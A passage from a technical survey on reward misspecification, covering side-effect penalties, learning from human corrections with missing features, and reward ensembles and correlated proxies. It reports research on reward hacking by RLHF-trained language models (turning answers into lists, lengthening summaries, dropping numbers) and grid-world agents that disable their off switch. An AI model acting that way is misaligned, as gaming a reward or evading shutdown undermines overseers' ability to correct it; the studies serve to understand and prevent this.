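A more detailed world model protects more things but, like a longer feature list, can leave the robot idle. If every way of doing a job changes 20 unknown features, such as floor wear or background noise, and each change has an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, all 20 are acceptable only 12% of the time. In the other 88% of cases, the robot must refuse the job, even if the objection is trivial.

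Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features so that the robot asks fewer questions. If the user feels the same about every box, one answer covers them all. They also allow a feature to be *revertible*, so that the robot may, for example, open a door if it closes it before finishing. This gives the robot more options than a ban would, but also more possible answers to plan for. The user also has to understand each feature. A question about one of Lavaland's 50 raw observation numbers, unlike one about a door, would not make sense to them.

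The rule assumes that features stay the same unless the robot changes them. If a colleague opens a door, the rule forbids every state that follows, even though the robot did nothing. In a busy office, a robot that applied the rule literally would have a reason to stop the colleague. Penalties for side effects therefore need a *baseline*, a description of what would have happened anyway.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

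*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the questions with a penalty. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the point that correcting a reward helps only if the agent can still earn the corrected reward. Breaking expensive equipment, for instance, makes many later tasks impossible.

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which need not include the true one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. For positive auxiliary rewards, the agent maximises

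$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards, and the denominator puts this on a common scale. The designer sets $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. These rewards contain no information about what the designer wants, yet five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Once the crate is stuck there, the agent can never again reach any state where the crate is elsewhere. Most random rewards give high numbers to some of those states, so getting the crate stuck lowers the best total the agent can achieve under most of them. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the best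 achievable values of different rewards are correlated.

A minimax regret planner evaluates the current policy under each candidate utility, while AUP evaluates what some other policy could achieve later. AUP also adds up the changes in attainable value across the auxiliary rewards instead of guarding against the worst one. An action that destroys all the value attainable under one of 30 equally scaled auxiliary rewards and leaves the other 29 unaffected incurs one thirtieth of the penalty for destroying it under all 30. So even including the true utility in the auxiliary set would not bound regret.

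AUP was tested in five small grid worlds. The agent was supposed to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning ahead with a model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
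| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The failures show how much depends on details other than the auxiliary rewards. Disabling the off switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty that counts only decreases doesn't discourage it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the negative changes in its penalty, so it may fail in the same way. If the penalty compares outcomes with the starting state, the pallet's ordinary movement counts as a change, so the agent blocks it. If the penalty compares them with what would have happened had the agent never acted, an intact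 vase counts as a change, so the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back.

The penalty can also stop the agent from doing anything useful. In these worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every $Q_i$ to zero. Finishing therefore brings a penalty of $\lambda$ and a net reward of $1-\lambda$, so the agent never finishes when $\lambda$ is above 1.

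### A larger test

Assigning a random number to every state is impractical when there are billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and green patterns don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game as a benchmark, had said that AUP needed more research before it could handle large, changing environments.

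The researchers let the agent explore at random and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without specifying that green cells mattered.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
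| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This is a considerable reduction for a reward that nobody designed, though its size is unstable. In a separate set of runs on the easy building levels, the same settings still left just over half of the side effects. Replacing the trained network with a random weighting of the image cut side effects by 48% in the task with new cells, but had little effect in the other tasks. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

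Penalizing every difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it usually earned no reward, so this penalty is better suited to environments that don't change on their own.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the $Q_i$ with scores from arbitrary evaluators and adjust $\lambda$ after each observed loss to keep the long-run loss rate below a chosen target. Their guarantee covers only losses that the loss measure records, so a harm it omits never raises $\lambda$.

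### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar incentive from an assumption about what happens next. After the current task, the agent will receive another one in the same environment, and nobody will reset the environment first. Each possible future task is to reach some state $g_i$, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The auxiliary reward is

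$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i\frac{1}{|S|}\,V_i(s),\qquad V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach $g_i$ from $s$. The weight $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then, because the method treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any step. The designer chooses the largest $\beta$ that still lets the agent finish its task. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves an intact vase unreachable, so each of those terms falls to zero.

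This gives the agent a reason to prevent other people from using things up. If a diner is about to eat a dish of sushi, all future tasks involving that dish are about to become impossible, and the agent can preserve them by taking the dish away. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state $s$ with $s'$, the state that a baseline policy such as doing nothing would have reached by the same time:

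$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right].$$

The agent now receives credit for a goal only to the extent that the baseline could also have reached it. If the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, $N_i(s')$ is infinite, so the agent gets no credit for saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, this reward never gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline.

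They compared it with a *reversibility* reward, which encourages the agent to keep its starting state reachable. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
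| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Reversibility fails in the last two worlds because the task requires an irreversible step. Once the agent can no longer return to the starting state, further damage brings no additional penalty. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximation still caused 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without an auxiliary reward.

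Krakovna and colleagues disagree with AUP's choice of baseline, which is to compare each action with doing nothing from the current moment. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so AUP gives it no reason to close the door. Comparing with doing nothing from the start fixes this, but that baseline also made Turner and colleagues' agent put the rescued vase back. Choosing between the baselines requires a judgement about which consequences to attribute to the agent.

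### Damage that leaves the agent's options intact

Both penalties depend on what the agent could do later, which is only a rough guide to what the designer values. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, these methods protect the agent's own future options. Frightening the cat for an hour barely affects those options, because the cat calms down. Turner and colleagues' analysis shows that AUP only lightly penalises changes that are easy to reverse, and they add that its auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from the agent. In such cases the penalty is small even if the world model represents the harm. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' rule forbids even a temporary change to the cat's mood if that mood is a feature.

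Krakovna and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues' method needs a set of state features, which adds to the designer's work. Their own method needs only states and a way to estimate distances between them. This makes it easier to apply to a learned world model whose variables have no names, but it also leaves no way to tell the agent that a particular change is acceptable.

All of these methods can account for features left out of the reward, but only if the world model represents them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box across a rug because its model doesn't include the rug. A clean rug and a dirty one are the same state to this agent, so both satisfy Zhang and colleagues' constraint, and each $Q_i$ and each distance to a future goal is the same for both. A stronger penalty would make the agent avoid the rug only by chance. To learn about the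 rug, the agent needs information from outside its model, such as a person objecting when it dirties the rug.

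## Human corrections that no candidate explains

A person who sees a robot dirty the rug can shout, press a stop button or push the robot's arm away. The correction gives the robot information from outside its model, but the robot can interpret it only with the features it already has. If none of them concerns the rug, the push will probably have changed some other feature, and the robot may wrongly conclude that the person was correcting that one.

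To make good use of an objection, the robot has to detect that its candidates don't account for it, obtain the missing feature from somewhere, and find out how much that feature matters. Most methods handle only one of these three steps.

### A push about a feature the arm lacks

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table while a person stands nearby. The arm follows the path $\xi_R$ with the lowest cost $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ holds a path's feature totals and $\theta$ the current weights. When the person pushes the arm, the program bends the planned path in the direction of the push to get a corrected path $\xi_H$. A standard learner then changes the weights to favour the corrected path:

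$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the person wants the arm farther from her body, but the arm's only feature is height above the table. Her push moves the arm away from her and also lowers it slightly. The learner registers only the change in height, so the arm carries the cup lower from then on and still passes close to her. A full posterior over $\theta$ wouldn't prevent this, because every candidate is about height.

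Bobu and colleagues detect the problem by looking for wasted effort. If the person had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down. The program calculates the smallest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u_H$:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. In a simplified two-dimensional case, a push of 4 units sideways and 3 down has a squared size of 25. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with a squared size of only 9, so $\hat\beta$ is 1/16. A push of 1 unit sideways and 3 down gives a $\hat\beta$ of 1, so it is much more likely to have been about height.

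To calibrate this measure, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm to correct its height, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers knew the purpose of each push, so they could hide features from the program and see how $\hat\beta$ changed. The estimate was significantly higher when the program had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a hidden feature mostly scored close to zero, but they still changed the known features enough to mislead a standard learner. From these data, the program estimates the probability that a push concerns a known feature and multiplies its learning step by that probability, so a push it can't explain leaves the weights almost unchanged.

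Twelve participants then tried both learners on a moving arm. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the desired path and measured how far the arm's feature totals were from that path's. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a longer paper from 2020, also reports how far the weights moved during learning.

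| Measure | Arm has the feature | Arm lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with the confidence estimate (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Smaller with the confidence estimate (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence estimate (p = 0.0046). They rated the two learners about the same on completing the task as they wanted and on understanding what they wanted. The estimate stops a push meant to correct the cup's angle from distorting the weight on height, but the arm still has no feature for the angle and can't learn to hold the cup upright. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot working closely with someone could instead stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low. For a robust planner, low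 confidence would also be a reason to stop relying on its regret bound.

### When a known feature explains the objection

The 2020 paper extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. The program keeps a joint posterior over the weights and the confidence $\beta$, using

$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{\exp\left(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)\right)}{\int\exp\left(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi')\right)d\xi'},\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert=1.$$

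A high $\beta$ means people choose nearly the best path for their weights $\theta$. At $\beta=0$, every path is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the demonstration gives no information about them. The weights need a fixed length because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions. The program raises a flag if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$.

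Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table in four scenarios. The candidates were 19 weightings of three features: efficient motion, height above the table and distance from a laptop.

| What the person tried to do | Feature known? | What the program concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every candidate |
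| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence for some demonstrations that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

In the third scenario, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also kept clear of the laptop. The known laptop feature explained these paths well, so the program did not flag them. Other participants took the shortest path around their body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. When the researchers combined all 12, confidence stayed low, though it was slightly higher for the weighting based only on the laptop.

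The fourth scenario shows the opposite error. The height feature adds up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path lowers the cup immediately and then slides it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so the program treated their demonstrations as careless even though it had the right feature. A few poor demonstrations can also reduce confidence sharply. In the first scenario, $\beta$ peaked at about 100 for one good demonstration but at about 1 for all 12 together, because two had passed too close to the laptop. The paper acknowledges that its method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

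A wrong model of behaviour can do serious harm even when the true utility is among the candidates. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated a person who considers only routes that end at a goal square, because she takes the word "goal" to mean the end. She therefore doesn't consider the best route, which avoids lava and never reaches the goal. The robot assumes that she considered and rejected it, and so infers badly wrong weights. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect a wrong assumption if the person does something its model rules out. Here, the model allowed what she did, so the robot had no such warning.

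### More evidence for the wrong candidate

The natural response to an ambiguous correction is to wait for more, which works if the true utility is in the posterior support. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) note in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that the posterior mean then converges to the true weights. If the true utility is outside the support, the posterior can still converge, but to a different utility.

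Take two candidates, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $n$ independent observations of a person's behaviour. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods, and the law of large numbers gives the average effect of each observation:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid w_1)}{p(x_i\mid w_2)}\;\longrightarrow\;KL(p^*\,\|\,p_{w_2})-KL(p^*\,\|\,p_{w_1}).$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution of the person's behaviour, and $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a candidate predicts it. If $w_1$ predicts even slightly better than $w_2$, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with $n$. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidates that predict best, even if they all predict badly. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved a general version of this result. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises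 Theorem under Misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) showed that under suitable conditions the posterior narrows around the best wrong candidate about as fast as it would around the truth.

Suppose a person wants a robot's arm away from her body and doesn't care about the laptop. The laptop is usually on her side of the table, so 70% of her pushes also move the arm away from it. The robot starts with two equally probable candidates. If she cares about the laptop, 80% of her pushes should move the arm away from it, and if she doesn't, 50% should. If 7 of her first 10 pushes move the arm away from the laptop, the probability that she cares about it is 63%. After 35 out of 50 it is 94%, and after 70 out of 100 it is 99.6%. The robot becomes almost certain of the wrong candidate because 80% is a better prediction of the actual 70% rate than 50% is.

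Testing how well the winning candidate fits could expose this error. If she moved the arm away from the laptop 80% of the time on average, a count of 70 out of 100 would be 2.5 standard deviations too low. But a program that also estimates $\beta$ can lower it until the candidate predicts exactly 70%. She then looks like someone who cares about the laptop but is a little careless. Estimating $\beta$ works well when no known feature fits her behaviour, but much less well when one partly fits it.

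More observations help only if the circumstances change. A hundred more pushes with the laptop in its usual place would only make the robot more confident. If the laptop were on the other side of the table, her pushes would move the arm towards it, and no single weight on the laptop would explain both sets of pushes.

### Missing features and superfluous ones

Milli and colleagues study orders instead of pushes. At each step, a person tells a robot which action to take, and she sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best under its estimate, even if she ordered a different one. With the right features, it eventually disobeys only when her order isn't the best one, so it does better than a robot that always obeys.

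They simulated this with 10 possible actions, and gave some robots too few features and others too many.

| Robot's features | Reward, compared with always obeying | Obedience, compared with the right features |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Can be lower | Lower |
| Some superfluous | Higher, and eventually as high as with the right features | Higher |

An order that serves a missing feature looks like a mistake, so the robot overrules it. Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, and with enough orders it learns that those features don't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few. Their robot avoids the problems of a long list described earlier because it acts on a single estimate instead of planning for the worst case, and it receives an order at every step without having to ask.

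They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. A robot that has all the relevant features should nearly always pass. It can fail if, for example, it is ordered to take the middle of three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), because no weights make that action the best. If the robot fails too often, it probably lacks a feature, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

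The test loses power as the feature list grows. With one feature, only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten actions can ever be best, so an order given for an unrelated reason fails the test 80% of the time. With nine or more features and randomly drawn scores, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so every order passes, even if the robot lacks many of the features the person cares about. A longer list leaves out fewer features but makes the remaining omissions harder to detect from single orders. The 2020 paper on robot arms also notes that some candidate in a rich set will explain almost any single input, so the robot needs many varied inputs before all of its candidates fail.

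### Teaching the arm a new feature

Low confidence doesn't identify what is missing, so *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* has the robot ask the person who pushed it, and the person answers by moving the arm. The method assumes that she knows what she was trying to correct.

1. When confidence in the known features falls below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For distance from a laptop, she starts above the laptop and moves outwards until she is comfortable with the distance.
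2. A neural network $\phi_\psi$ learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. Earlier states in a trace should have higher values than later ones. The starting points of different traces should have about the same value as each other, and so should the end points.
3. The program adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero, returns to the push that it couldn't explain, and updates the weight.

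The network learns from pairs of states, and allows for some human error by using

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\phi_\psi(s)}+e^{\phi_\psi(s')}}$$

for the probability that the feature is stronger in $s$ than in $s'$. A little teaching produces a lot of data this way. Ten traces of 20 states each provide 1,900 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that should be equal.

The alternative is to ask for complete demonstrations and learn a reward directly from the raw state. The new method needed less data than this and learned rewards that generalised better to new situations, in experiments with a physical arm and a user study in simulation. For the tests of feature learning, an expert taught six features, including the cup's angle and distance from a person, using 20 traces for most of them and 40 for the two hardest.

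This can bring an omitted feature into the candidate set, but only if the raw state contains the relevant information. The arm's raw state included the positions of its joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand, so no number of traces could teach it to treat a full cup differently from an empty one. Even when the information is there, the network may rely on the wrong part of the raw state. Training on positions and orientations together led the network to learn accidental correlations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. Someone had therefore already decided which kind of information the missing feature depended on.

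*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a version in which the person teaches every feature, one at a time, before teaching the reward that combines them. Because no unexplained push prompts the teaching, this version depends on the person remembering everything that matters, which the business students usually failed to do.

Neither version gives a robust planner a range for the new weight. Suppose a push $u_H$ changes only the new feature, and the person dislikes effort at a rate $\lambda$ per unit of squared force, as in Bobu and colleagues' model. If she would rather push than leave the arm alone, her weight $w$ on the feature must satisfy

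$$w\ge\frac{\lambda\lVert u_H\rVert^2}{\Phi_{\text{new}}(\xi_R)-\Phi_{\text{new}}(\xi_H)}.$$

The push gives a lower limit on how much the person cares about the laptop. If one light push is enough to move the arm clear, the person could be mildly annoyed or afraid of losing a year's work. Max regret also depends on the upper limit, and finding that limit requires evidence about what the person would give up to protect the laptop.

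### Questions about features already on the list

Preference questions can supply this kind of evidence. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues use them for features that their earlier detector flags because those features' values vary widely between demonstrations. To screen out irrelevant features, they have a language model judge each feature ten times and use the majority judgment.

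Because the prior on the flagged features is flat, most of the program's uncertainty is about them. The program picks the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should reduce that uncertainty the most, so the two trajectories usually differ on the flagged features. It can also show the person a list of these features with a request to concentrate on them.

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the demonstrations gave poor information about one or two of the relevant features. Across all 20 combinations of scene and poorly demonstrated features, the method's reward was 13.0% higher than standard preference learning's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The 30.8% advantage mentioned earlier came after four questions in the stove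 scene, when the poorly demonstrated features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. When the detector flagged a feature that had been demonstrated well, the program discarded useful information and started from a worse position.

Asking people to concentrate on the flagged features had mixed results in simulation. With one flagged feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell. If the person considers only distance to the laptop, her answers show whether she wants more or less of it, but not how much she would tilt the cup to get it. The program limits the length of the weight vector, so as the weight on the laptop grew, the other weights had to shrink. Finding the range of a weight therefore requires questions that make the person trade that feature off against others.

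In a user study, 12 participants each answered ten questions about the coffee task under each condition, once with distance to the laptop badly taught and once with distance to the person badly taught. Both the new prior and the request to concentrate on one feature significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them worked best. The request also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer it, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

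This study tested the questions but not the detector, because the researchers simulated the faulty demonstrations and told the program which features those demonstrations had taught badly. The researchers also told participants the task's four objectives, all of which were on the program's list.

The method still needs a list of candidate features. Merker and colleagues allow the list to come from an engineer, a language model or a feature-learning method, so a feature taught through traces could be added with a flat prior. But the detector can't measure a feature that isn't on the list, so it could show that the demonstrations had taught every listed feature well even if they left out something important.

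A feature can also measure less than its name suggests. In the paper's trial with a real robot arm carrying a knife around a kitchen, the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop. Two positions equally far from the centre get the same score, even if one is above a corner of the stove and the other is clear of its side. Learning the exact weight on this feature would not help the program distinguish them.

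## Candidate sets without a feature list: reward ensembles and correlated rewards

A feature such as the distance to the centre of the cooktop can fail because somebody chose in advance what to measure. Two kinds of candidate set don't need a list of features. A *reward ensemble* is a handful of neural networks that score behaviour directly from raw data, and each network is a candidate. A *correlation-defined set* contains every reward function that agrees well enough with the proxy on familiar behaviour. An ensemble still depends on its training data, while a correlation-defined set depends on a reference policy and on a number for how closely the proxy tracks the true utility.

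### Several reward models instead of one

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict the choice by scoring each response. Training usually uses the same formula as the robot arm's feature traces, in which a larger gap between the two scores means the person is more likely to pick the higher-scoring response.

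Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. Some of these responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them, which is a form of *reward hacking*. Ensembles are used in the hope that reward models trained with different random seeds make different mistakes, so a response that exploits one model's mistakes will score poorly with the rest.

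Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this works. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to the source document.

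The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained on. At the largest size, their mean accuracy in predicting which Reddit summary people preferred was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. The human choices had left much of the reward undetermined, which the accuracy figures did not show.

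An ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the members disagree. Taking the minimum is maximin with five candidates, and it has the zero-point problem from the three-plan example. People's choices determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each reward model could add its own constant to every score for that prompt. To address this, the researchers added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

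The simplest way to use the combined score is to generate several responses and keep the best. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

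Pretraining each reward model from scratch takes a lot of compute, but it produced more of the useful disagreement. Pessimism in combining the rewards mattered less. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Ensembles with different pretraining also did best under RLHF, which moves the language model much further. The larger reward model used as a judge had learned from the same human choices, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. The researchers found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge.

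### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then found several behaviors that the language models had learned from RLHF and that the ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of the assistant responses in the human data were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected responses. After training against an ensemble, roughly half of the model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. In the task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

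A simple decomposition shows why combining the scores did not help. Suppose member $m$ gives a response the score

$$R_m=u^*+b+e_m,$$

where $u^*$ is the response's true utility, $b$ is an error that all the members share and $e_m$ is an error of that member alone. Averaging over more members shrinks the individual errors but leaves $b$ unchanged. The standard deviation between members contains only the individual errors, so subtracting it does not penalise $b$ either. The minimum is $u^*+b$ plus the lowest individual error. No rule that sees only the scores can tell a shared error from true quality.

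The researchers argue that the members share errors because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from those examples. RLHF pushes the language model toward outputs unlike the training examples, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

All five candidates scored lists too highly, and so does any weighted average of them. Lists were not an omitted feature, since every network had the formatting in its input. As with a posterior, the true utility lay outside the support. Ensembles can also omit features, such as whether medical advice worked for the person who followed it, if the text doesn't record that.

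Most later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some designs that give one shared network several output layers and others that use LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a fixed network. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles were better at preventing reward hacking. Another design averages the parameters of several reward models into one. This smooths out individual errors but leaves a single candidate, so there is no disagreement to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on LoRA and parameter averaging covers only models with the same pretraining, so it loses the diversity that had helped most, which came from different pretraining.

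Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) report similar results in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true utility. An ensemble raised the proxy score more than any other method, from −0.29 to −0.17, but raised the true score the least, from 15.97 to 16.12. Two methods based on correlation, explained in the rest of this section, reached true scores of 16.51 and 16.32. The comparison covers one task, and its "true utility" is itself a learned model.

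Another use for several rewards is to vary the behaviour instead of scoring it pessimistically. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution $\rho$ over reward functions. They draw $n$ responses at a time and count only the best one under each reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\left[\max_i R(y_i)\right].$$

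Suppose one reward has a probability of 70% and the other 30%, and each gives 1 to a different response and 0 to everything else. A policy that maximises the average reward always gives the first response. Maximin gives each response half the time. With $n=2$, the new objective gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%. This suits a user who will see several responses, but a user who sees only one gets the right response 58% of the time, compared with 70% under the average-reward policy. The method takes the distribution over rewards as given, so if every reward in it favours lists, the responses will vary but still be lists.

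### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

An ensemble has too few candidates to cover every shared error. The opposite approach is to include every reward function that is consistent with some fact about the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests using the fact that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have in mind.

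Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible because traffic usually flows well when cars move fast. But the autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramp, so cars already on the highway speed up while those on the ramp stay stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the designer saw no sign of this problem in ordinary driving.

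To make this precise, let $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measure of a reference policy, such as a model of human driving, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1. Let $\mathbb{E}_0$ be the average over the state-action pairs it visits. Shift and rescale the proxy and the true utility so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under this average, and call the results $\tilde u$ and $u^*$. Their correlation is then

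$$r=\mathbb{E}_0\left[\tilde u(s,a)\,u^*(s,a)\right].$$

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that $r$ is above zero. They say reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's. Some earlier work assumed that the proxy is within a fixed distance of the true utility in every state, which rules out cases like the blocked ramp, where the two differ enormously. Correlation places no limit on how far they can differ in states the reference policy never reaches.

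Liu and colleagues turn this definition into a candidate set:

$$U_r=\left\{u:\;\mathbb{E}_0[u]=0,\quad \mathbb{E}_0[u^2]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_0[u\,\tilde u]=r\right\}.$$

A candidate can be any function of the state and action, so the set covers overlooked features without anyone naming them. The first constraint gives the reference policy a value of 0 under every candidate, which sets the zero point for maximin. The second fixes the scale, which does not affect which policy is best but does mean that the guarantee is in standard deviations of the true utility. The designer may not know how much one standard deviation is worth.

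### The worst candidate for a policy

To use maximin, the planner has to find the candidate in $U_r$ that is worst for each policy. Liu and colleagues do this with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting each candidate into two parts gives the same answer more directly:

$$u=r\,\tilde u+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;z.$$

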